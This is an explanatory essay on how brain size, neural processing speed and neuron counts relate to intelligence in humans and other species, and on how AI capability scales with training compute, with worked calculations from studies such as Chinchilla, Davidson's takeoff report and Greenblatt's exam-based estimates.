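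Genç and colleagues think that the brains of high scorers have cleared away unneeded connections, leaving small, simple dendritic trees that carry signals with less noise. Goriounova and colleagues found larger, more branched trees in patients with high IQs. Both sets of measurements can be right, even though the interpretations conflict, because the scan Genç and colleagues used estimates how much of the tissue neurites fill. That depends on the number of neurons per cubic millimetre as well as the size of each. If one person's neurons each had 20% more dendrite length than another's, but there were 25% fewer of them per cubic millimetre, the total dendrite length in that space would be 10% lower (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). Goriounova and colleagues suggested this explanation, arguing that large neurons take up more room and so sit further apart.

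Their explanation implies that people with higher IQs have fewer neurons per cubic millimetre. The Danish post-mortem study does not support this. It found no clear relationship between IQ and either neuron number or cortical volume, but it was too small to rule out a modest difference.

The cortex is so thin that a two-millimetre voxel in a diffusion scan often includes some of the fluid outside it, as *General Microstructure Factor Analysis of Diffusion MRI in Gray-Matter Predicts Cognitive Scores* (2025) notes. Estimates of neurite density may therefore be less accurate in people with a thinner cortex. Researchers could test the proposed reconciliation directly by doing diffusion scans of patients before brain surgery, then measuring both the dendrites and the spacing of the neurons in the removed tissue.

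## Timing studies: processing speed and intelligence

In the brain tissue that Goriounova's team studied, neurons from patients with higher IQs kept their electrical pulses sharper during rapid firing. Long before anyone could record from such cells, psychologists suspected that more intelligent people think faster. From the 1970s they tested the idea with tasks so easy that nearly everyone gets them right and people differ only in how long they take. *Binet's Error* compares people doing these tasks to computers that run the same program on processors of different speeds. The analogy matters for AI because an engineer can make a model run faster without changing the model itself.

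### Reaction time

Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area using a small device with a screen and five buttons. In each of 20 trials of the simple test, participants pressed one button when a zero appeared. In each of 40 trials of the four-choice test, they rested two fingers of each hand on buttons labelled 1 to 4 and pressed the one that matched the digit on the screen. The pause before each digit varied randomly between one and three seconds, so participants couldn't time their presses in advance. They also took a ten-minute test of verbal and numerical reasoning.

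| Average age | Simple reaction time | Correlation with test score | Four-choice reaction time | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 290 ms | −0.27 | 539 ms | −0.44 |
| 50 | 318 ms | −0.30 | 623 ms | −0.47 |
| 69 | 354 ms | −0.32 | 729 ms | −0.53 |
| All three groups together | | −0.36 | | −0.58 |

The correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Mixing ages inflates the correlations in the last row, which weaken to −0.30 and −0.49 after adjusting for age.

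These correlations correspond to small differences in time. Among the 30-year-olds, the SD of four-choice reaction time was 72 milliseconds, so a person one SD above average on the reasoning test would respond about 32 milliseconds (0.44 × 72), or 6%, sooner than average.

The simple test has a reliability of only 0.67, against 0.92 for the four-choice test, which partly explains its weaker correlation with intelligence. Correcting the middle group's correlations for this gives −0.37 for the simple test and −0.49 for the four-choice test, so the four-choice test's is still stronger. An earlier review of 50 years of research found the same trend, with correlations rising in strength from −0.22 for simple reactions to −0.40 with eight choices.

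Four-choice reaction time therefore predicts test scores better than brain volume does, and about as well as the best predictions from brain scans. But the comparison favors reaction time, because alertness and motivation affect both the reaction time test and the reasoning test. The reasoning test also gave people only ten minutes for 65 questions, which favors those who work quickly. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* found correlations of −0.17 to −0.36 between processing speed and reasoning, and notes that time limits on the reasoning tests may have inflated them.

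### Inspection time

The inspection time test lets people take as long as they like to answer. Two vertical lines, one clearly longer than the other, flash on a screen, and a pattern then covers them so that the viewer can't rely on an afterimage. The viewer says which line was longer. The computer varies how long the lines stay visible, and the score is the shortest exposure at which the viewer is reliably right.

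Grudnik and Kranzler's meta-analysis, quoted in Quotables' *proxy measures of iq* (2018), covered more than 4,100 people. The average correlation between inspection time and IQ was −0.30, or −0.51 after correcting for flaws in the studies. The corrected correlation was similar for adults (−0.51) and children (−0.44), and for tests using sounds and tests using lines.

The corrections strengthen the correlation between inspection time and IQ from −0.30 to −0.51, which raises the share of variance explained from 9% to 26%. If the inspection-time scores had a reliability of 0.7 and the IQ scores 0.9, correcting for unreliability would mean dividing −0.30 by the square root of 0.7 × 0.9, which gives only −0.38. The rest of the increase would have to come from other adjustments, such as the one for range restriction. The true correlation is probably between −0.30 and −0.51.

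### Timing the brain's response

Researchers can also time the brain directly with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single flash is too small to pick out from the brain's other activity, so people repeat a task many times, as *An Investigation of the Slope Parameters of Reaction Times and P3 Latencies* describes, and researchers average the recordings. Activity unrelated to the flash tends to cancel out, falling to about a tenth of its size after 100 trials. Researchers name the peaks in the remaining wave by their polarity and order, so the P3 is the third positive peak. Its latency is the time from the flash to the peak, typically 300 to 400 milliseconds.

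*Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?* (Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn, 2017) reports EEG recordings from 122 people aged 18 to 60 during three tasks. Participants pressed a key to show where a cross had appeared, judged whether a digit had been in a list they had just seen, and judged whether two letters matched. Most repeated all three tasks about eight months later. Between the two sessions they took two intelligence tests, one of them a battery of 45 tasks.

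The team measured five peaks. The timing of the three later ones, which reflect attention, memory and decisions, correlated with g at −0.89 and so accounted for about 80% of the variance in g. Reaction speed in the same tasks correlated with g at only 0.43.

The two earliest peaks, at around 100 to 130 milliseconds, came slightly later in people with higher g (a correlation of 0.33). If more intelligent people's brains were faster throughout, for example because of better myelin, their early peaks should have come sooner too. But the early latencies had reliabilities of only 0.27 to 0.42, so this is a weak test of that idea.

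### How combining measurements raises a correlation

Earlier studies had found much weaker links between brain-wave timing and intelligence, often −0.2 to −0.4 for the P3 and sometimes none. The −0.89 correlation is so much stronger because the team used factor analysis to estimate what all the later latencies had in common across tasks and sessions, then correlated that common factor, rather than any single measurement, with g.

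Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2023), in *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?*, repeated the work with 148 new people. Their results show that combining latency measurements strengthens the correlation with g. The common factor correlated with g at about −0.64. It accounted for about 11% of the variance in a single latency, so the two correlate at √0.11, or 0.33. A single latency should therefore correlate with g at about 0.33 × −0.64, or −0.21.

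Averaging several latencies raises this, because what they share adds up while their separate errors partly cancel. If each measurement correlates with g at r, and any two of them correlate with each other at q, the average of k measurements has this correlation with g:

combined r = r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × q)

With r = 0.21 and q = 0.11, combining nine latencies (three peaks in each of three tasks) gives a correlation of 0.46. As the number of latencies (k) grows, the correlation approaches r ÷ √q, or about 0.63. Factor analysis estimates this limit directly from a finite number of measurements.

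The limit is sensitive to small errors in q. If q were 0.08 instead of 0.11, the limit would be 0.74, and a sample of 150 people is too small to estimate q that precisely. In the replication, the team also processed the recordings in 12 ways, varying the filter, the reference electrodes and the method of timing a peak. Eight of these versions gave an estimate of the correlation between the common factor and g, ranging from −0.49 to −0.78. Two measurements of the same latency by different methods shared only about 27% of their variance on average.

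Schubert and colleagues now think that −0.89 was probably too high, because correlations that large are extremely rare in research on differences between people. The replication still supports a strong link, with brain speed explaining between 24% and 61% of the variance in g, but the same research group carried out both studies. These percentages also apply only if brain speed is measured without error. One latency from one recording would explain about 4%, less than brain volume does.

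### Separating speed from caution

A person may respond slowly because they think slowly or because they want to be sure. Psychologists separate the two with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person choosing between two answers gathers evidence gradually. The running total of evidence starts halfway between two thresholds, one for each answer, and drifts towards the correct one while random noise pushes it up and down. The person responds when the total reaches either threshold.

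The model has three main quantities. The drift rate, v, is how quickly evidence for the correct answer builds up. The distance between the thresholds, a, represents caution. The remaining time goes on seeing the stimulus and pressing the key. If we measure evidence in units that set the noise to 1, the model gives:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × v))

average decision time = (a ÷ 2v) × tanh(a × v ÷ 2)

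Here tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. Take three people who each need 0.30 seconds for seeing and pressing:

| Person | Correct answers | Average reaction time | Drift rate (v) | Caution (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88% | 0.49 s | 2 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 95% | 0.64 s | 2 | 1.5 |
| Chloe | 95% | 0.45 s | 3 | 1.0 |

In the model, Ana and Ben gather evidence equally fast, and Ana reacts sooner only because Ben waits for more of it. We can calculate Ben's caution (a) and speed of gathering evidence (v) from his results. His accuracy of 95% implies that a × v is about 3, and his decision time of 0.34 seconds implies that a ÷ v is 0.75. Only a = 1.5 and v = 2 fit both. Chloe is as accurate as Ben but only as cautious as Ana, so she must gather evidence faster. With real data, researchers also use the spread of the reaction times to estimate how long seeing and pressing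 take.

Schubert and colleagues report that, across many studies, more intelligent people gather evidence faster but are no faster at seeing the stimulus or moving their fingers. Older adults, by contrast, do worse than younger ones on speeded intelligence tests because they take longer to see the stimulus and move their fingers, not because they gather evidence more slowly. Brain-wave results broadly fit this pattern, since *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* links intelligence only to the later peaks but age to some early peaks as well.

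Drift rate measures how much useful evidence arrives relative to the noise, so clearer signals would raise it even if neurons worked no faster. The programme of the intelligence researchers' 2026 conference (ISIR, 2026) lists a lecture by Anna-Lena Schubert that starts from neural noise to explain why mental abilities are correlated.

### Speeding people up

If processing speed causes intelligence, making people faster should raise their intelligence test scores. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues tested this in *Faster, but not smarter* (2018) using nicotine, which quickens reactions. In a double-blind experiment, they gave 47 people nicotine through the skin in one session and a placebo in another. Nicotine shortened reaction times and P3 latencies on a memory task with digits, but it did not significantly change scores on an intelligence test. They concluded that speed does not cause intelligence,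 and that some structural feature of the brain may affect both.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The conference version, *Faster equals smarter?*, gives a p-value of 0.078 for the intelligence test, which misses the usual threshold but is not clear evidence of no effect. If nicotine made people faster by 0.2 SDs, and the whole correlation of 0.43 between reaction speed and g were causal, test scores would rise by 0.2 × 0.43 × 15, or 1.3 IQ points. With 47 people and a test reliability of 0.9, the standard error of the average change would be about one point, so the experiment would usually miss a gain that small. If the link were as strong as 0.89, the gain would be 2.7 points, which the experiment would probably have detected. The result is therefore evidence against g being almost entirely speed, but it provides little evidence about a modest effect.

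An earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, found that people scored significantly higher on a reasoning test in a session where they smoked than in one where they did not. The 2018 experiment is the better test because participants in the earlier one knew whether they were smoking, and if they were regular smokers, withdrawal may have lowered their scores in the session without smoking.

Causation could also run from intelligence to processing speed. Deary, Allerhand and Der, in *Smarter in Middle Age, Faster in Old Age*, found that people in the Glasgow study with higher test scores at age 56 tended to be faster at 69.

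### Genes for speed and genes for ability

Davies, Lam and colleagues (2018) compared genetic results for cognitive ability in 300,486 people with results for reaction time in 330,069 UK Biobank volunteers (*Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci influencing general cognitive function*). The genetic correlation between reaction time and cognitive ability was 0.25, almost the same as that between brain volume and intelligence. The reaction-time scores were noisy because they came from only four trials per person. This noise makes it harder to find the relevant variants, but it should not lower the genetic correlation, because random error is not inherited.

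If speed causes ability, genetic variants that make people faster should also raise their test scores. Of the 2,022 variants significantly linked to reaction time, only 1,070 (53%) had effects on cognitive ability in the expected direction, barely more than chance. By contrast, 71% of the variants linked to cognitive ability had matching effects on reaction time.

The variants come from far fewer separate regions of the genome, 42 for reaction time, so both percentages are rough. Even so, the percentages fit badly with the idea that faster reactions are a main cause of higher ability, and better with the idea that ability, or something that underlies it, affects speed.

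### Running faster and answering better

The drift-diffusion model also distinguishes a faster processor from a better one. If everything in Ana's head ran twice as fast, including the noise, her decision time would halve from 0.19 to about 0.10 seconds, but she would still be right 88% of the time. Chloe is right more often because her evidence is stronger relative to the noise, and a change in speed would not affect that ratio.

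Similarly, an AI model that runs on chips twice as fast gives the same answers in half the time. Training compute is measured in operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations produces the same model whether it takes one month or three. Faster chips can improve quality indirectly, because a developer can fit in more training before a release date, or a model can work through more reasoning steps before a deadline. Forecasters already count the additional training as compute, so counting the chips' speed as well would count the same gain twice.

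A time limit can hide the difference between working faster and being able to solve harder problems. A machine that was sped up would get further through a ten-minute test and score higher, even though it still could not solve any problem that was beyond it before. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* found, in data from 1,176 young adults, that people with higher g were quicker on simple speed tests but took longer over complex decisions. Part of their advantage on hard problems may come from working longer before they answer.

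## Comparisons between species

People's brains rarely differ in volume by more than about half, so predicting what a brain ten times larger would do means extending the relationship between brain volume and intelligence in humans far beyond the size of any human brain. Tenfold differences are common between species. A chimpanzee's brain has about a thousand times the volume of a great tit's, and a human's has three to four times the volume of a chimpanzee's.

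No test scores a crow and a gorilla on the same scale, and the two differ in far more than brain size. Researchers can usually rank species on a task, but a ranking does not show how much performance changes with brain size.

### Brain size and body size

Larger animals have larger brains, and researchers long assumed that much of the extra tissue was there to run the larger body. They therefore preferred the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body. Scott Alexander's *Neurons And Intelligence* gives one common version of the formula:

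expected brain weight = constant × (body weight)^0.66

If brain mass scales with the two-thirds power of body mass, an animal eight times heavier than another should have a brain about four times heavier. The encephalization quotient is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the mass predicted for its body size. Humans have a quotient of about seven compared with other mammals and three compared with other primates, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*. But capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, even though gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

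In 2007 the psychologist Robert Deaner and three colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted a ranking of primate species by their performance on many kinds of task. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the size of the whole brain predicted the ranking well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. The size of the neocortex, which scientists often call the thinking part of the brain, also predicted the ranking well, but no better than the size of the whole brain.

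Deaner thought that some correction for body size was probably still necessary. Without one, it would be hard to explain why men and women have similar IQs, or why elephants and whales, whose brains are larger than ours, do not seem smarter than we are.

Later primate studies are mostly consistent with Deaner's findings. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* found that memory performance across 41 species correlated with total brain size, and that the encephalization quotient did not predict it. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* identifies absolute brain size and the neocortex's share of the brain as the best predictors across primate studies.

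Results outside that group of studies are less consistent. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* calls the link between brain size and cognition highly controversial. It cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which brain size relative to body size predicted success at solving problems. According to innovations-report's *Primate brain size does not predict their intelligence*, a German team gave lemurs the same set of tests that others had given to monkeys and apes, and the lemurs did almost as well with much smaller brains.

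The disagreement arises partly because body size accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size between primates, as *Whatever you want* points out. This overlap roughly triples the standard errors of the coefficients for brain size and body size, so a few dozen species are too few to separate the effect of a large brain from that of a large body with any confidence.

### The self-control experiments

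In the broadest single experiment, MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 567 animals of 36 species two tasks that test whether an animal can hold back an obvious but wrong movement. In one, the animal learned that food was always in a certain place, then watched the experimenter move it. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall.

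Absolute brain volume predicted performance better than any other measure. The study used a phylogenetic analysis, which accounts for shared ancestry. If ten monkey species all inherited large brains and good self-control from one ancestor, they count as closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

The tasks test only a narrow part of intelligence, though. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that they cover only one form of self-control. Great tits have since passed the cylinder test 80% of the time, almost as often as crows and apes (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018, *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*). Even guppies, whose brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean's sample, performed about as well as mammals and birds in *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks*. It is far more likely that the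 tasks measure little of general ability than that guppies are about as clever as many mammals.

### Counting neurons instead of volume

Birds of the crow family are a harder case because they do well on much more than one task. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) found that these birds matched great apes on the cylinder test, in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to a wider set of abilities. Yet a raven's brain is only about a thirtieth the volume of a chimpanzee's. Among the birds, however, those with larger brains did better, as Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains*.

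The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons across species, and her work suggests an explanation. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so neuron number rises more slowly than volume. Primates largely escape this, and their neuron number rises about in proportion to brain size. Birds, which have to stay light enough to fly, pack very small neurons tightly together. Alexander gives densities of about 7,000 neurons per milligram of tissue for elephants, 25,000 for humans and up to 200,000 for birds. (The human figure is lower than the one from the Danish post-mortem studies, which used a different method, so the ratios deserve more trust than the numbers.)

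A raven's brain has a thirtieth of the volume of a chimpanzee's. If its neurons are packed eight times as densely, it still has only about a quarter as many. But *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* reports that parrots and crows have as many forebrain neurons as some other primates with much larger brains, or more.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, tried to check whether neuron numbers predict intelligence across animals as different as birds and primates. It asked people to rate the intelligence of unnamed animals from descriptions of what they can do. People rated birds about as highly as primates with similar numbers of neurons. This is a reasonable attempt at a common scale, but the ratings measure how impressive people find a list of behaviours, not intelligence directly.

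Cortical neuron counts also help explain why elephants are less intelligent than humans despite having larger brains. Most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has about 5 billion, compared with about 15 billion in a human's. Pilot whales are an exception, since one count gives them about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number, and nobody has shown that they are smarter than people. The biologists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, in a review that Alexander quotes, found the best match with intelligence by combining the number of cortical neurons with how closely they are packed and how fast their fibres carry signals. Whales have loosely packed neurons and slow fibres. The combination fits the ranking of species better, but each added factor also makes it easier to fit any ranking.

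### What a larger brain costs

Packing and signal speed matter because a bigger brain has to connect cells that are further apart. One reader of Alexander's post calculated how this limits the number of neurons, assuming that every fibre crosses the brain and keeps the same thickness. Doubling the brain's diameter gives it eight times the volume, but each fibre is twice as long, so only four times as many neurons fit. The number of neurons then rises with the two-thirds power of volume, so a brain with ten times the volume has only 4.6 times as many neurons.

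In a brain with ten times the volume and the same shape, signals would have about 2.15 times as far to travel. Thicker fibres would carry them faster but leave less room for neurons. In primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to brain size, which suggests that their brains avoid some of this problem, perhaps because a smaller share of their connections are long.

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A large head also makes birth more dangerous, though this may not strictly limit brain size, since people with above-average heads are born safely and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

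AI developers face versions of the first two constraints, in electricity and in the time chips spend exchanging data, but they can pay for more of both. The size at which evolution stopped enlarging the brain is therefore weak evidence about where larger AI models would stop improving.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses the chimpanzee to estimate the "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by what people earn from doing them. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and slightly more than three times as many synapses. Davidson allows perhaps another threefold for better "software", meaning a better-designed brain. Together, these make a human brain equivalent to roughly ten (3 × 3) chimpanzee brains.

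Davidson converts this into training compute in two ways. The first treats the brain's capacity as the size of a model, so a tenfold difference takes 100 times the compute, or 2 OOMs. The second compares the computation each brain performs while learning. He assumes that the two species learn for about the same length of time, so a tenfold better brain performs ten times as much computation, or 1 OOM.

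Nobody has measured the threefold software gain, and the answer depends on it heavily. The table repeats the calculation with other values, before rounding.

| Software gain | Treating the brain as a model | Comparing lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9× (1.0 OOM) | 3× (0.5 OOM) |
| 3× (Davidson's guess) | 81× (1.9 OOMs) | 9× (1.0 OOM) |
| 10× | 900× (3.0 OOMs) | 30× (1.5 OOMs) |

The first method squares the software gain as well as the size. If better software made each operation as useful as three, the gain would count only once, and the total would be 9 × 3, or 27 times the compute (1.4 OOMs).

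Davidson also makes the comparison with rats, whose brains have about a hundredth as many synapses as ours. With an allowance for software, the difference is 3 OOMs, which becomes 6 under the first method. Under the second, the 3 OOMs become 4.5, because human childhood is about 30 times longer and this adds 1.5. Both figures assume that rats could do 20% of human cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. Davidson thinks that is not a crazy idea but finds the same assumption more plausible for chimpanzees.

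If either animal could really do less than 20% of the tasks, the comparison covers more than the gap, and the true gap is smaller than the calculation implies. But AI abilities are uneven, so the last tasks could take much more compute than a comparison of whole brains suggests, which would make the gap larger. Davidson's weak best guess from the animal evidence is 3 OOMs, with 1 OOM plausible, and he gives that evidence a weight of two on a scale of one to five.

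Human data give a rough estimate of how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from brain size. Tripling a brain's volume takes about 11.5 successive increases of 10%. At 3.5 IQ points per increase, an average person whose brain shrank to a third of its volume would lose 40 points and have an IQ of about 60. People with that score talk, follow stories and often hold jobs, which chimpanzees do not. Size alone therefore explains only part of the difference, unless IQ falls much faster with size in smaller brains.

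### Why human ancestors' brains grew

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar view from evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that if quadrupling the brain of an early ancestor such as *Australopithecus* had been enough to make a human, it would not have taken millions of years, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He concludes that most of the difference must lie in better algorithms, meaning how the brain processes information.

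Yudkowsky then asks why the brain grew at all. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking brought little further benefit, the brain should shrink to save energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so at least some improvements in the brain's algorithms must have increased the benefit of a larger brain for survival and reproduction. He allows that in very recent evolution, further improvements may have reduced the brain's total energy use instead.

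The earlier growth shows the direction of the returns, but their size is another matter. Suppose the benefit of a brain rises with the *k*th power of its size times the efficiency of its algorithms, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and its cost rises in proportion to its size. Selection enlarges the brain until a little more tissue costs as much as it adds. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient, the brain then grows by this factor:

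growth in brain size = g^(k ÷ (1 − k))

A fourfold larger brain could come from algorithms 1.4 times as efficient if *k* is 0.8, four times as efficient if *k* is 0.5, or 256 times as efficient if *k* is 0.2. The fossil record shows how much the brain grew, but not *k* or how much the algorithms improved. A richer diet could also have enlarged the brain by making its energy needs easier to meet, with no change in algorithms. *k* also combines two effects that Yudkowsky separates, the extra thinking that comes from a larger brain and the extra offspring that come from thinking better.

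Yudkowsky draws one firmer conclusion, that human intelligence did not need a hundredfold larger brain. He takes this as evidence against the view that each equal step in ability always requires multiplying the hardware. This evidence is weak because nobody knows how many equal steps separate *Australopithecus* from us. Two doublings of brain size plus better algorithms would also fit that view.

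### Language and accumulated culture

Chimpanzees learn from their own experience and a little from watching others, while people also learn what earlier people worked out, through speech and later writing. Some forecasters argue that this ability to learn from others explains much of the human advantage. Toddlers and chimpanzees perform about equally well on tests of handling objects and short-term memory, but toddlers are far better at learning from others. For most of their history, humans with brains like ours built nothing like modern technology.

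On this account, the step from chimpanzee to human combined a somewhat larger brain with vastly more training data. Language models have had that data from the start, because developers train them on what people have written, so making them bigger cannot provide the same gain again.

Yudkowsky sets out the argument and several replies. Chimpanzees who could pass skills directly to one another would probably still never understand linear algebra, so a capable brain and a shared culture depend on each other. Humans may also be only slightly past the threshold. AI systems can copy themselves and could share a skill completely, which people cannot do. However, starting to share a little knowledge may matter far more than perfecting the sharing. Yet the printing press, which only improved on writing, seems to have brought larger gains than writing did.

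Other defenders of scaling reply that brain size made language possible, so a further increase in scale might produce an equally important ability that nobody has yet imagined. That could be true, but one past case is weak evidence. The objection more clearly affects Davidson's figure of 1 to 2 OOMs, which assumes that brain size and software account for the whole difference between the species. If shared knowledge produced a large part of that difference, the same compute produced a smaller gain, and the figure is probably too low for AI systems already trained on human writing.

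## AI measurements: how capability rises with training compute

Comparisons between species leave the effect of brain size uncertain because animals also differ in many other ways. AI developers can train one design at many sizes and compare the results directly. They find that a model's prediction error falls very slowly as compute rises, but its exam scores can go from poor to excellent with a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. Forecasters care more about the scores, and some convert them into human standard deviations.

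### Compute-optimal scaling

The compute for a pretraining run depends on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens of text it reads. Each parameter takes about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained hundreds of models to find the best balance. It trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With similar compute, Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The team concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter, an approach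 called compute-optimal scaling.

At that ratio, training compute is 120 times the square of the number of parameters. A model trained with 10^25 operations would have about 290 billion parameters, and one trained with 10^26 would have about 910 billion. Ten times as much training compute therefore makes the model only √10, or about 3.2, times as large, and it takes about 3.2 times as much compute to run.

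Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula for the loss, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.336 + 411 ÷ D^0.283

The loss can't fall below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would often guess the next word wrong. The formula gives a loss of 1.85 for 10^25 training operations and 1.80 for 10^26. Ten times more compute therefore reduces the part of the loss above 1.69 by 29%, but the total by less than 3%.

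Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by Toby Ord, cites a 2020 OpenAI study in which halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute. Ord says that such a return would count as failure in most fields. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord describes each leap as "very perceptible". He concludes that the scaling laws show poor but predictable returns, and that the value of the resulting systems may grow much faster than their measured quality.

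### Why test scores can jump

A small drop in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's published losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

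Long tasks help explain the jumps. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the proof 8% of the time (0.95^50). If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it succeeds 61% of the time. Even if the model improved gradually, someone who saw only the finished proofs would think it had suddenly learned to do mathematics. Scores averaged over many different tests rise more smoothly.

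Scores also depend on training that the pretraining loss does not reflect. Kaplan used a general index of ability to compare models with nearly equal pretraining losses, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored 137 and o3, which OpenAI had trained with far more reinforcement learning, scored 149.

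### From an exam percentile to standard deviations

Forecasters can express an AI system's progress in human terms by converting its percentile among human test-takers to standard deviations (SDs) on a normal curve. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 did better than about 40% of test-takers on the American law school admission test (LSAT), and that the text-only GPT-4 did better than about 83%. The 40th percentile is 0.25 SDs below the mean and the 83rd is 0.95 above it, so GPT-4 scored 1.2 SDs higher than GPT-3.5.

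In the 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt did this for five exams. Training GPT-3.5 took about a tenth as much compute as training GPT-4. Greenblatt estimated the gap in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs, because OpenAI had probably kept GPT-3.5 small to make it cheap to run. The last two columns show each gain divided by the low and high ends of that OOM range.

| Exam | GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 (SDs) | SDs per OOM if the gap was 1 OOM | SDs per OOM if the gap was 1.5 OOMs |
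|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| LSAT | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The largest figure in the table is also the least certain. GPT-3.5 got the lowest possible grade in calculus, which placed it anywhere from the bottom to the 7th percentile. GPT-4's gain is about 1.5 SDs if GPT-3.5 was at the 7th percentile and about 2.3 SDs if it was at the 1st. The choice of exams also matters. Greenblatt's list does not include the American bar exam, on which OpenAI reported a rise from about the 10th percentile to the 90th, or 2.6 SDs.

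Greenblatt also looked at OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. o1 did about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 about 1 SD better than o1, on both Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thought the gap between o1-preview and o1 was plausibly similar.

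From this evidence, Greenblatt estimated about 1.2 SDs per OOM of effective compute, with "huge error bars". His estimate from brain size and IQ is higher, at 2 to 6 SDs per OOM, and it raised his overall estimate slightly. The 1.2 figure assumes that developers also use part of each OOM to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed.

As an alternative, Greenblatt proposed that each OOM improves a model's rank in a profession by a factor of 20. In a profession of two million people, this would take a model from 1,000th place to 50th, while a gain of 1.2 SDs would take it to about 7th. The two rules diverge at the top because the tail of a normal curve thins out quickly. Greenblatt suspected that the SD rule overestimates the speed of progress among the very best humans and that the rank rule underestimates it beyond them.

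### The evidence from Go

Go players have ratings on the Elo scale, which is built on the chance of winning. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should win this share of games:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

A lead of 300 points means winning about 85% of the time, and a lead of 700 points means winning about 98%.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates from Go results that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 Elo points. The human range is about 2,800 points, so a program needs 4 to 9 doublings, or 1.2 to 2.8 OOMs, to cross it. If we take that range to be about 5 SDs, the distance from the median to the best of two million players, Go programs gained 1.8 to 4.2 SDs per OOM.

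Greenblatt reached a similar range, 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, from a single training run of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself. Between hours 15 and 40, its rating rose from 2,400, about the level of the 1,000th-best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best human. The gain was perhaps 1.9 SDs for 2.7 times the compute, or a little over 4 SDs per OOM.

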